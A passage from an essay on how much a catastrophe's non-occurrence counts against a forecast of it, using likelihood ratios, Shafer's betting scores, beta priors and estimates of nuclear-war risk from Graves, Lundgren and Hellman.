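| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 | about 92% |

An onlooker who was undecided now has good reason to side with the 10 per cent forecaster. One who trusted the 90 per cent forecaster at 9 to 1 is now undecided, which is a big change but doesn't refute that forecaster. The third onlooker, who started at 99 per cent, has barely moved and has made no mistake in the arithmetic. If that change seems too small, their starting confidence must have been too high.

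According to Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, people who follow Royall commonly call a likelihood ratio of 8 or more strong evidence and anything lower weak. By that convention the good outcome, with a ratio of 9 to 1, barely counts as strong evidence. Tokhadze calls the cut-off arbitrary and warns against attaching much significance to it. Hacking had a more basic doubt, which Vieland (2016) takes up, about whether a likelihood ratio of a given size has any particular interpretation. For someone with prior odds, at least, the ratio is the factor by which the outcome changes those odds.

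The ratio is also more useful for judging the Yugoslav assessment of 1951 than arguing over the phrase "serious possibility". Among Kent's colleagues on the Board, estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. No attack came, which favours the lowest estimate over the highest by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, but over Kent's own 65 per cent by only about 2.3 to 1. So the outcome gave the Board some evidence, though not much, about which members had judged the danger better.

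The comparison often works even when the lower forecast is imprecise. If the reassuring forecaster says only that the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, the good outcome had a probability of more than 0.8, and the ratio against the 90 per cent forecast is between 8 and 10. A vague high forecast weakens the comparison more. A forecaster who said "more likely than not" can claim after the date to have meant 51 per cent, and then the good outcome favours the 10 per cent forecast by less than 2 to 1.

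### The most that survival can count against a forecast

There is a limit to how much any critic can make of a good outcome. Call the forecast probability of catastrophe *p*. The forecaster gave the good outcome a probability of 1 − *p*. No rival can have given it a probability above 1. The likelihood ratio against the forecast is therefore never more than

1 / (1 − *p*)

and it gets that high only if the rival was certain that the catastrophe wouldn't happen. For a 90 per cent forecast the limit is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the 10 per cent forecaster, with a ratio of 9, is already close to it.

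| Forecast probability of catastrophe | Ratio in favour of a 10% rival | Ratio in favour of a 1% rival | Limit for any rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 2.48 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |

A good outcome is weak evidence against a 60 per cent forecast, whatever the rival forecast is. Someone who was undecided between that forecast and a 10 per cent one should still have a credence of about 31 per cent in the 60 per cent forecast afterwards. The maximum likelihood ratio against a forecast reaches Royall's threshold of 8 only when the forecast is 87.5 per cent. Below that, one good outcome is never strong evidence by his convention, even in favour of someone who was sure that nothing would happen.

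If the catastrophe doesn't come, that is ten times as much evidence against a forecast of 99 per cent as against a forecast of 90 per cent. Yet 99 sounds only slightly worse to a frightened reader, and either number would justify much the same precautions. A forecaster who has good grounds for 90 therefore gains very little by saying 99 for emphasis.

### Why a bad outcome can count for more

Survival is even weaker evidence when the forecasts being compared are low. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, they give the good outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, a ratio of 1.1. Someone who gave the two forecasts equal credence beforehand should now have a credence of about 52 per cent in the 1 per cent forecast, up from 50.

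The difference between those forecasts can matter a great deal in practice. The earlier example of a $1 million precaution against a $50 million loss was worth buying at any probability above 2 per cent. The 10 per cent forecaster should buy it and the 1 per cent forecaster shouldn't. After the good outcome, people who skipped the precaution may feel that events proved them right, but a ratio of 1.1 is almost no evidence that they were. (Many good outcomes in a row can add up to more, as the next section explains.)

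If the catastrophe had happened, it would have favoured the 10 per cent forecast over the 1 per cent one by 10 to 1. The same imbalance appears between a 90 per cent forecast and a 1 per cent forecast:

- A bad outcome favours the 90 per cent forecast by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90 to 1.
- A good outcome favours the 1 per cent forecast by 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9 to 1.

The good outcome is the weaker evidence here because the 90 per cent forecaster gave it a 10 per cent chance, while the 1 per cent forecaster gave catastrophe only a 1 per cent chance. Catastrophes are not inherently stronger evidence. If the forecasts were 90 and 10 per cent, either outcome would favour the forecaster who thought it more likely by 9 to 1. If they were 99 and 10 per cent, a good outcome would be the stronger evidence, favouring the lower forecast by 90 to 1, while a catastrophe would favour the higher one by 9.9 to 1.

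One disaster can harm a reassuring forecaster more than one quiet year helps them, but this is fair because, by their own forecast, disasters are rare. Suppose the chance really is 1 per cent. Then the ratio in favour of the 90 per cent forecast will be 90 with a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 with a probability of 0.99. The average is 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × (0.1 / 0.99) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The rarity of the large ratio offsets its size, so a forecaster who is right cannot expect the ratio to favour the other forecast on average.

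### Betting against the forecaster

That average of 1 also makes a bet fair, and some mathematicians prefer to explain the subject through betting. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, credits the idea to the French mathematician Jean Ville. Cournot's principle rules out a very improbable event, while Ville's version rules out a betting strategy that multiplies the money it risks by a large factor. Shafer and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk have developed a theory of probability from Ville's idea.

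In the simplest game, the forecaster's probability *p* is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. A sceptic may buy or sell as many tickets as they like at that price, as long as they can't lose more than the money they started with. Their final capital is

*K* = *K*₀ + *s*(*y* − *p*)

where *K*₀ is the starting capital, *s* is the number of tickets bought (negative if the sceptic sells), and *y* is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't.

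Suppose the price is 90 cents and the sceptic has $1. They sell ten tickets and collect $9, which brings their money to $10. They pay out all of it if the catastrophe happens and keep it if it doesn't. They can't sell more than ten tickets, because each one would lose them 10 cents in a catastrophe and they have only $1 to cover the losses. At a price of *p* dollars, they can sell at most 1 / (1 − *p*) tickets, and if they sell that many, a good outcome multiplies their dollar by the same number, which is the limit in the table.

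The two numbers agree because every bet implies a rival forecast. Shafer calculates the implied probability of each result by multiplying the forecaster's probability by the factor by which that result would multiply the sceptic's money. For the sceptic who sells ten tickets, this gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the good outcome and 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the catastrophe, so they are betting as if safety were certain. A sceptic who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent should sell only about 8.9 tickets, which leaves $9 after a good outcome and 11 cents after a catastrophe. Those amounts are, in dollars, the likelihood ratios for the 10 per cent forecast against the 90 per cent one.

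The bets can be imaginary. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), Shafer writes, "I am betting merely to make a point." It therefore doesn't matter that nobody could collect winnings if the world ended.

### Why a large gain discredits the forecast

If the 90 per cent forecast is correct, the sceptic who sells ten tickets will end up with $10 one time in ten and nothing the other nine, which averages $1. They can't expect a profit, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) emphasises that no way of designing the bet will change that. So if the sceptic does make a large profit, either they were lucky or the forecaster's price was bad.

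Markov's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce a large gain. If an amount of money can't go below zero and averages $1, it can't reach $100 more than 1 per cent of the time, because those occasions alone would push the average above $1. In general, if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the probability of multiplying the stake by *k* or more is at most 1 / *k*. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also gives a stronger result by Ville for a series of bets. The probability that the sceptic's money will ever pass *k* times the starting stake is at most 1 / *k*.

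A researcher can turn this into a fixed threshold. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial in which the investigator starts with an imaginary $1, bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, and rejects the hypothesis if the money reaches $40. That threshold corresponds to a 2.5 per cent risk of rejecting a true hypothesis. A $1 bet against a forecast of catastrophe would reach $40 after one good outcome only if the forecast was 97.5 per cent or higher.

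Shafer doesn't think a general threshold is necessary. In *ERCIM News* in 2026, he asks how large a betting score has to be to discredit a forecaster and answers, "It depends." It depends partly on the reputations of the people involved, and he finds cautious, expert betting over many rounds more persuasive than careless betting based on magical thinking. This requires personal judgement, so a forecaster's friends and enemies will reach different conclusions, but they can at least agree on the score. Under the 5 per cent rule, a good outcome refuted a forecast of 95.1 per cent but not one of 94.9 per cent. In the betting test, the scores against those forecasts are 20.4 and 19.6, so nobody has to treat the two forecasters differently.

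The test also doesn't depend on whether a probability is a credence or a chance. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, says it doesn't matter whether the forecaster's probabilities are objective, subjective or something else, only whether they are good forecasts given the knowledge and skill of the person testing them. This is a better reply to the Cosmos Institute than Borel and Lévy could give, because it covers middling probabilities as well as extreme ones. If a sceptic bets everything on survival at the odds implied by a P(doom) of 30 per cent, they will multiply their money by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, if there is no catastrophe. One good outcome can therefore count against the 30 per cent forecast, but only slightly.

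To score a vague forecast, one that covers a range of probabilities, *E-values as statistical evidence* has the sceptic play a separate game against each probability and report the smallest final sum. Against "more likely than not", that sum is $2 after a good outcome, however alarming the forecaster sounded. Kent's "almost certain" covered roughly 87 to 99 per cent, so a sceptic could report about $7.70.

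Shafer's rules also prevent a sceptic from reporting only their winning bets. Someone who bets $1 against each of several forecasts by the same person, or based on the same theory, has to report the total. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of ten different disasters, and nine of them happen, as often as forecast. The sceptic gets $10 back from the bet on the disaster that didn't happen and loses the other nine bets, so they finish with the $10 they started with. A newspaper that reported only the disaster that didn't happen would be reporting only the bet that grew tenfold.

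According to a principle in Shafer's 2026 statement, if 100 forecasters all give 99 per cent to the *same* disaster, a large score against every forecaster tested discredits all of them. A sceptic who bets $1 against each, $100 in total, will have $10,000 if the disaster does not happen.

### The dispute over priors

These scores alone are not enough to determine what to believe. Royall separated three questions that people tend to confuse: what the evidence supports, what to believe, and what to do. The 9 to 1 ratio concerns only the first. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior, and deciding what to do requires knowing the stakes as well.

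Priors are harder to justify than likelihoods. Titelbaum (2024) explains that the content of a hypothesis can fix the likelihood. If the hypothesis is that the chance of catastrophe is 0.9, the good outcome has a probability of 0.1. The content doesn't similarly fix how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Doctors can estimate the prior for a common disease by counting cases, but Sober points out that nobody can do this for general relativity, because no one drew the laws of nature from an urn of known composition. There are also no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

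Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, advises people to be Bayesians when the priors have empirical support and otherwise to "change the subject" from what to believe to what the evidence shows. This suits a scientist writing up an experiment. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger objects in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without priors, so likelihoodists leave people without guidance. The objection is serious for forecasts of catastrophe, because a government deciding whether to keep paying for flood defences can't set aside the question of what to believe.

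But the comparison may not need very precise priors. Tokhadze argues that to compare two hypotheses, people need only the ratio of their priors, which they can often estimate from things like simplicity and past predictive success without having a probability for either hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* goes further and allows a range of ratios. Suppose a committee can agree only that the 90 per cent forecast was between equally plausible and nine times as plausible as the 10 per cent forecast. After the good outcome, the odds on the 90 per cent forecast are between 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so every member should now think the 10 per cent forecast at least as probable.

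Anyone who still favours the 90 per cent forecast must therefore have thought it more than nine times as plausible as the alternative to begin with, and it is reasonable to ask them why. They may have a good reason, such as a well-understood mechanism that had caused similar disasters before. Pointing out that the forecast allowed for survival doesn't answer the question, because the 9 to 1 ratio already takes that into account.

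Tokhadze admits that the method sometimes fails because people can't agree even roughly on the ratio of priors, as in the argument over whether God designed the physical constants so that life could exist. Some forecasts of unprecedented catastrophe are probably like this. In those cases the sensible course is to report the likelihood ratio and admit that the remaining disagreement is about priors.

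### Rivals invented after the date

A critic who has seen the outcome can always make up a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. Tokhadze illustrates this with a machine that selects some, all or none of ten numbered tickets. It may be selecting at random, with a 50 per cent chance for each ticket, or following a fixed rule that gives the same selection every time. It selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of that selection was 1 in 1,024 if the machine was selecting at random, and 1 if its rule was to select exactly those four. The likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of the fixed rule, but nobody should be convinced, because any other selection would have produced the same ratio for some other rule.

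Bayesians can deal with this through the prior. Suppose an onlooker gives the random hypothesis a prior of one half and divides the other half equally among the 1,024 possible rules. The rule that selects 0, 4, 6 and 8 then starts out 1,024 times less probable than the random hypothesis, and the evidence makes the two equally probable. The evidence also eliminates the other 1,023 rules, so the onlooker's credence that the machine is random is still one half, as it should be. If the machine then makes the same selection again, the random hypothesis becomes 1,024 times less probable than the rule, which this time was identified before the selection.

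Mayo doesn't think priors solve the problem. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), she argues that an account of evidence is defective if it lets people find a rival hypothesis that the data support maximally, and that adding priors afterwards doesn't repair it. In *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), she cites the statisticians Egon Pearson and Jerzy Neyman, who held in 1930 that nobody can tell whether a likelihood ratio is large without knowing how often ratios of that size occur when the hypothesis is true. A critic who makes up a rule for the ticket machine after seeing the results will get 1,024 to 1 every time, even if the machine is random.

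A bare good outcome passes this test much better. There are only two possible results, so a critic who waits for the outcome has only two perfectly fitting forecasts to choose from. If nothing happens, the critic can claim that the catastrophe was never going to happen, which gives 10 to 1 against the 90 per cent forecast. If it does happen, the critic can claim that it was bound to, which gives 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. When the 90 per cent forecast is correct, the misleading 10 to 1 will therefore turn up only one time in ten. The critic also gains almost nothing by waiting, since a 10 per cent forecast made beforehand already gives 9 to 1 after a good outcome.

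Still, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood isn't necessarily the one to believe. Hacking gives the example of an army that captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176. If the numbers start at 1, the guess with the highest likelihood is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, because any larger total would make that number less probable. It would be rash to plan a battle on that guess. Likewise, a good outcome gives the most support to the hypothesis that there was no danger, but that isn't a reason to conclude that there was none.

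The problem with invented rivals returns when a critic or a defender adds detail. A critic might claim that the crisis was always going to end with one particular officer making one particular decision, and so get a ratio in the millions. A defender might claim that the danger was grave but that some unnoticed safeguard was certain to stop it, which fits the good outcome better than even the 10 per cent forecast does. Both hypotheses deserve low priors. The defender has also abandoned the original forecast, because if a safeguard was certain to work, the chance of catastrophe was never 90 per cent. The betting test excludes both hypotheses, since a sceptic has to bet before the outcome and nobody could have bet on a detail that no one had thought of.

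Ignoring every hypothesis that someone thinks of late would be too strict. Russell's list of three futures was missing at least one, and people noticed only because none of the three arrived. A late hypothesis should get the prior it would have deserved if someone had proposed it in time. *Inductive Logic* points out that adding one never raises the credence of a hypothesis already on the list. After the good outcome, the undecided onlooker has a credence of 10 per cent in the 90 per cent forecast and 90 per cent in the 10 per cent forecast. Suppose the onlooker then realises that a 1 per cent forecast had been just as plausible as either. If the onlooker starts again with a prior of one third for each, the good outcome changes the credences to about 5 per cent in the 90 per cent forecast, 45 per cent in the 10 per cent forecast and 50 per cent in the 1 per cent forecast.

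## What survival says about the remaining danger

The onlooker who gave the 90 per cent and 10 per cent forecasts equal credence now has a credence of 10 per cent in the higher forecast and 90 per cent in the lower one. If the same danger returns next year with the same chance of catastrophe, the onlooker should put the risk at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, down from 0.5 before the first date.

Another observer could have started with the same 50 per cent estimate and been right not to change it. How much survival lowers the estimate of the remaining danger depends on what the original estimate was based on.

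### Three ways to reach 90 per cent

Suppose several engineers each say there is a 90 per cent probability that a dam will burst this winter, and the dam holds.

One engineer was 90 per cent confident in a theory that the dam's foundations had dissolved, which would make it certain to burst. She thought the dam was perfectly sound if the theory was wrong. The dam's survival strictly falsifies the theory, so she should now put the risk for next winter at zero.

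A colleague had records of many identical dams in identical valleys, nine in ten of which burst each winter. He was sure, from these records, that each dam had a 90 per cent chance of bursting. One dam that held gives him no reason to change that estimate, so he should say 90 per cent again next winter.

A third engineer put the chance of failure at 0.99 if the builders had used poor concrete and 0.81 if they had used better concrete. She had no idea which they had used, so she gave each a probability of 50 per cent, and her average was also 0.9. The dam had a 0.01 chance of surviving with poor concrete and a 0.19 chance with better concrete, so after it survives, she gives poor concrete a probability of 5 per cent and better concrete 95 per cent. Her estimate of the risk for next winter is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.81, or about 82 per cent.

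All of them gave survival a probability of 0.1, so a sceptic would have won the same amount by betting against any of them. But the villagers below the dam would get very different advice about moving back.

One formula covers all these cases. Let *m* be the average chance before the date, and let *V* be the variance, meaning the average squared distance between the possible chances and *m*, weighted by credence. The probability of surviving once and then having a catastrophe is *m*(1 − *m*) − *V*. Dividing by the probability of surviving, 1 − *m*, gives

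risk next time = *m* − *V* / (1 − *m*)

| Source of the 90 per cent | Variance *V* | Risk after one good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credence in certain catastrophe, 10% in no danger | 0.09 | 0% |
| Equal credence in chances of 0.99 and 0.81 | 0.0081 | about 82% |
| Known chance of 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

The formula assumes that the chance is the same on both occasions and that the first result has no influence on the second.

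People can find out which kind of 90 per cent a forecaster means by asking, before the date, what probability they will give for next year if nothing happens. A forecaster who answers "90 again" claims to know the chance, while one who answers "close to zero" is staking the forecast on a theory. Without an answer in advance, the forecaster can present the number as a bold theory before the date and as a known chance afterwards.

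### Dynomight's revolvers

The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, illustrates the difference with a dinner party where the host brings out a box of identical revolvers, half of them empty and half fully loaded. A guest picks one at random, holds it to their head and pulls the trigger. A guest who survives can then pay the host $60 and get $100 back if the revolver is empty. The guest should pay, because surviving means the revolver is empty and the $40 profit is guaranteed.

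At another dinner, every revolver has three bullets and three empty chambers. The surviving guest gets the same offer, except that the host looks into one chamber at random and hands over the $100 if that chamber is empty. This time the guest should refuse, because they would gain $40 half the time and lose $60 the other half, an average loss of $10.

Both guests faced a 50 per cent risk of death and both heard a click. The guest at the first dinner learns from the click that the gun is harmless, while the guest at the second learns nothing from it because they already knew what was in the gun. Dynomight adds that the reasoning is the same if the guest aims at the ground before pulling the trigger and goes home if the gun goes off. Some philosophers, however, think that survivors are not entitled to use their own survival as evidence, a claim that a later section examines.

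Most real dangers fall between the two dinners. If half the revolvers held five bullets and half held one, the risk would again start at 50 per cent, and a click would lower it to about 28 per cent. Buying the $100 bill would then be worth about $12 on average, but the risk would still be too high to justify pulling the trigger again.

Dynomight also describes someone who takes up juggling chainsaws, does it every weekend for a few months without an accident, and announces that it is perfectly safe. A friend can reasonably disagree, because there were strong reasons to think chainsaw juggling was dangerous before anyone tried it, and a few months of luck don't outweigh them.

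### Adding up quiet years

Catastrophes such as nuclear war have no single deadline, so people often express the danger as a chance per year. Dynomight puts the chance of a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis at 4 per cent a year, and the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war at 25 per cent, which together give a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. No nuclear war occurred in the 62 years after 1962. If the chance was exactly 1 per cent each year, the probability of that was 0.99^62, or about 54 per cent, so it is not surprising.

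Someone certain that the chance is 1 per cent should still say 1 per cent after those 62 years, like the guest who knows that every revolver is half full. Someone unsure of the chance should lower their estimate, and statisticians have a convenient way to calculate how much.

Call the yearly chance *q*. The probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each value of *q* is, and its height is proportional to

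*q*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b* − 1)

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that set its shape. The average value of *q* under this prior is *a* / (*a* + *b*). To take the quiet years into account, multiply the curve by their likelihood, (1 − *q*)^*n*. This just replaces *b* with *b* + *n*, so the average after *n* quiet years is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior is equivalent to having already watched the world for *a* + *b* years and counted *a* catastrophes. Real quiet years are added to that imaginary total. A run of 100 quiet years should therefore halve the estimated yearly risk if *a* + *b* is 100, but lower it by only about 1% if *a* + *b* is 10,000.

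| Prior with an average of 1% a year | Imaginary years | Estimate after 62 quiet years | Estimate after 1,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 49.5 | 50 | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 99 | 100 | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 990 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 0.50% |
| *a* = 100, *b* = 9,900 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.91% |

Dynomight compares a broad prior and a narrow one, both averaging 1 per cent. The 62 years lower the averages to about 0.637 per cent for the broad prior and 0.986 per cent for the narrow one. Beta priors equivalent to about 109 and 4,400 imaginary years of observation, respectively, would give the same results.

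Dynomight prefers the broad prior because the politics that might lead to a nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to know its probability precisely. That seems right, since a prior with the weight of 4,400 years of evidence would be odd for weapons that nobody had built before 1945. The years without a nuclear war therefore lower the original estimate, but by less than half.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance also affects long-range forecasts. With a known chance of 1 per cent a year, the probability of 1,000 quiet years is about 1 in 23,000. With the prior worth 100 years, the probability is 99 / 1,099, or 9 per cent, because the yearly chance might be far lower than 1 per cent. Simply compounding a yearly estimate over a millennium assumes that the yearly chance is known exactly.

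### Seventy years without a nuclear war

In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, the statistician Graves (2019) took a list of published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war and calculated what each would imply for the 70 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, if the probability had been constant. The highest estimate was 7 per cent, the top of a range from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. A constant 7 per cent a year would have meant a 99 per cent probability of at least one nuclear war by 2019, so Graves calls that figure "clearly not plausible" as a constant.

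| Constant yearly chance | Probability of 70 quiet years | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 1 |
| 1% | 49% | 1.9 |
| 3% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 7% | 0.6% | 150 |
| 10% | 0.06% | about 1,500 |

The 70 years without nuclear war are enough to reject a constant annual risk of 7 per cent under the earlier 1 per cent test, but not under Buffon's threshold. They are also strong evidence for 0.1 per cent over 7 per cent, but they favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by less than 2 to 1. At 1 per cent a year, a child born today has about a 55 per cent probability of seeing a nuclear war within 80 years, compared with about 8 per cent at 0.1 per cent a year.

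Graves's calculation doesn't refute Barrett and colleagues, because they did not claim that the chance had been 7 per cent every year since 1949. They modelled one route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack, and 7 per cent was the upper end of their uncertainty range. A chance of 7 per cent in a few bad years, with much lower chances in the others, would easily fit the record of no nuclear war.

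In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Stanford engineer Hellman (2022) argues that the risk of nuclear war was roughly 1 per cent a year before Russia invaded Ukraine. He reaches this figure by ruling out ones ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 per cent a year, he would have expected six nuclear wars in 60 years, and the probability of none would have been about 1 in 400. At 0.1 per cent, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years without changing its ways. Hellman finds that too optimistic because he would expect ten to twenty crises like Cuba in that time, each with more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war.

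The argument against an annual risk of 10 per cent is much better than the one against 0.1 per cent. A crisis every 60 years with a 10 per cent chance of war comes to about 0.17 per cent a year, which is nearer to 0.1 than to 1. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, each would need a 60 per cent chance of leading to war. Hellman does put the chance per crisis at "greater than 10%", and there are other routes to nuclear war, so his estimate of 1 per cent could still be right. But the years without nuclear war don't favour it over 0.1 per cent, because they rule out only the high figures.

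### How near misses enter the estimate

Quiet years provide little evidence about small risks, so researchers look to the more informative occasions when war seemed close. They usually split the yearly risk into how often dangerous incidents occur and how often one leads to war. A year with no incidents is evidence that they are rare, while an incident that ends peacefully is evidence that they are more common than people hoped, but also some evidence that they seldom lead to war.

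The economist Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, applied the beta arithmetic to both parts. For the Cuban missile crisis, he started with two estimates of the odds of war. President Kennedy put them between one in three and even, which is higher than the 25 per cent that Dynomight attributes to him. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100. Lundgren weighted the two estimates equally to get a prior of 21.3 per cent.

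He then assumed that a war would have needed a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of all such provocations would have led to nuclear war. The prior for a provocation was therefore 42.7 per cent, and he gave it the weight of little more than one imaginary crisis. There was no such provocation, and adding one real crisis to the imaginary ones cuts the estimate almost in half:

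- before: 0.5 / 1.172 × 0.5 = 21.3 per cent
- after: 0.5 / 2.172 × 0.5 = 11.5 per cent

The 11.5 per cent figure is an estimate of how likely the crisis was to lead to war. Although the war didn't happen, the estimate is useful for judging how dangerous another crisis like it would be.

Graves, by contrast, gave incidents like Cuba an average chance of 8 / 18, or 44 per cent, of leading to nuclear war, using a prior worth 18 imaginary incidents. Adding two peaceful endings to that prior would lower the chance only to 40 per cent. Neither weight comes from data, so what survival in 1962 showed depends on how confident anyone was entitled to be beforehand about a crisis of that type.

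Graves counted just two serious incidents, Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and estimated an average gap of 57 years between them. He gives an 11 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, but his two components seem to imply about 27 per cent, because 1/57 × 0.44 is about 0.8 per cent a year, compounded over 40 years.

For accidents and false alarms, Lundgren used a list of 20 mishaps by the radiologist Alan Phillips, doubled it to allow for Soviet secrecy, and added others that had since come to light. He weighted them by how easily someone could have mistaken each for an attack. A false warning of incoming missiles counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap in a crisis, because leaders would have had 15 minutes or less to decide. The total was 100 units of risk. In his view, the only mishap that had amounted to a real mistake was the false alarm that Stanislav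 Petrov caught in 1983, when the warning system showed five American missiles on their way.

Petrov had no hard evidence that the alarm was false, and the procedures required him to treat it as genuine. Lundgren therefore counted the incident as an error by the Soviet command that one man happened to stop. He estimated a 34.9 per cent probability that mishaps would cause a nuclear war during the Cold War. Leaving out the Petrov incident would have lowered his estimate to 14.6 per cent.

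Someone could just as well argue that the Soviet system included Petrov, that his job was to use his judgement, and that the safeguard therefore worked. Lundgren mentions this reading but doesn't adopt it. Whether the incident counts as a near-catastrophe affects the estimate more than decades of quiet do, because he assumed few mistakes in his prior, a beta distribution with a small *a*. One extra catastrophe or near-catastrophe raises *a* from 0.5 to 1.5, which triples the numerator, while one more quiet unit hardly changes the denominator.

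Lundgren put the probability of nuclear war during the Cold War at 44.3 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year, by combining the risks from crises and mishaps. His estimate rose to 60.9 per cent when he included the possibility that a conventional world war might have turned nuclear and allowed for how easily there could have been more crises and mishaps. Both estimates already take the absence of nuclear war into account. If 60.9 per cent is right, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was about 39 per cent, so avoiding it was somewhat lucky but not miraculous.

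The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. When Lundgren halved or doubled every factor in the optimistic direction, his estimate fell from 60.9 per cent to 16.4 per cent, and when he did the same in the pessimistic direction, it rose to 94.7 per cent. He insists that such ranges don't justify believing whatever one likes, and that the average is the best estimate his evidence allows. That is fair given his model, but several of its inputs, such as the 50 per cent chance that an invasion would lead to nuclear war, are his own guesses, and more quiet years would do little to test them.

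Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, were more cautious. They collected 60 historical incidents and worked out 14 ways a nuclear war could start, but declined to calculate a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. One of their cases is a Soviet submarine that American ships forced to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. According to some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the submarine was never close to firing.

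People can also learn decades later that an incident was more dangerous than they thought. The Americans who estimated the odds in 1962 didn't know that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes or that there were battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. Graves reports that in 1992 Fidel Castro told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, that the battlefield weapons would have been used against an invasion. These discoveries make Bundy's 1 in 100 harder to defend, even though the outcome of the crisis hasn't changed.

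### Luck, skill and changed conditions

Many people take the long peace as proof that nuclear deterrence works, and the astronomer Martin Rees, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), accepts that in a sense it did, but he denies that this makes it a wise policy. Anyone who plays Russian roulette with one or two bullets will probably survive, but the gamble is still foolish unless the stakes are extraordinary. Rees would not have accepted even a one in six chance of nuclear war to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe that was otherwise certain. His argument is about whether the policy was wise, not how likely war was. A foolish gamble with favourable odds will probably turn out well, so a good outcome can't show that the gamble was worth taking.

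Rendall (2022) points out in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that people tend to credit survival either to luck or to skill, although it can easily be both. A passenger who lands safely is right to thank the pilot and the engineers, but planes with good pilots sometimes crash. A run of successes can make people careless about the things that produced it. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, many successful flights had made NASA officials increasingly relaxed about small flaws in the shuttle's design. They were right that each flight was some evidence of safety, but wrong to worry less because of it about flaws that had their own explanation and could themselves cause a disaster.

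Rendall also argues that any lasting risk becomes a near certainty in the long run. This is true if the yearly chance is constant, but not necessarily if it falls. If the chance of war were 1 per cent this year and shrank by a twentieth every year after that, the probability of war ever coming would be only about 18 per cent. Rendall would reply that the risk is not falling so steadily, and he makes an exception for radical change in international relations.

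A rising or shifting danger is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on quiet years, because the beta formula assumes that the danger is the same every year. Lundgren shows how badly that assumption can fail. In the later part of the Cold War, both sides were under pressure to launch as soon as they detected an attack, before incoming missiles could destroy their own. He puts the risk of a crisis like Cuba at 14.1 per cent without that pressure and 36.9 per cent with it. The last severe crisis he counts was in 1973 and the first known false missile warning of the later kind was in 1979, so the two dangers never coincided. The quiet years are therefore weak evidence about the risk in a year with both.

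Hellman made the same adjustment for Ukraine. Before the war he had compared the risk to playing Russian roulette about once every 15 years. In October 2022 he wrote that the world was now playing once for each year the war continued, a chance of about 17 per cent a year. The war went on for at least three more years without a nuclear attack. On Hellman's estimate, the probability of three such years was (5/6)^3, or 58 per cent, so they count only slightly against the estimate. The 60 quiet years before the invasion count even less, since he never claimed that the risk was that high then.

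### Warnings that keep failing

When people warn of a catastrophe for years and none comes, critics often say the warnings have been wrong every time. The blogger Scott Alexander replies with the example of an experimental drug, in an essay also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The patient also ignores the doctor's warnings against 250 mg and later 500 mg, and is fine both times. Now convinced that the doctor is a fraud, the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies.

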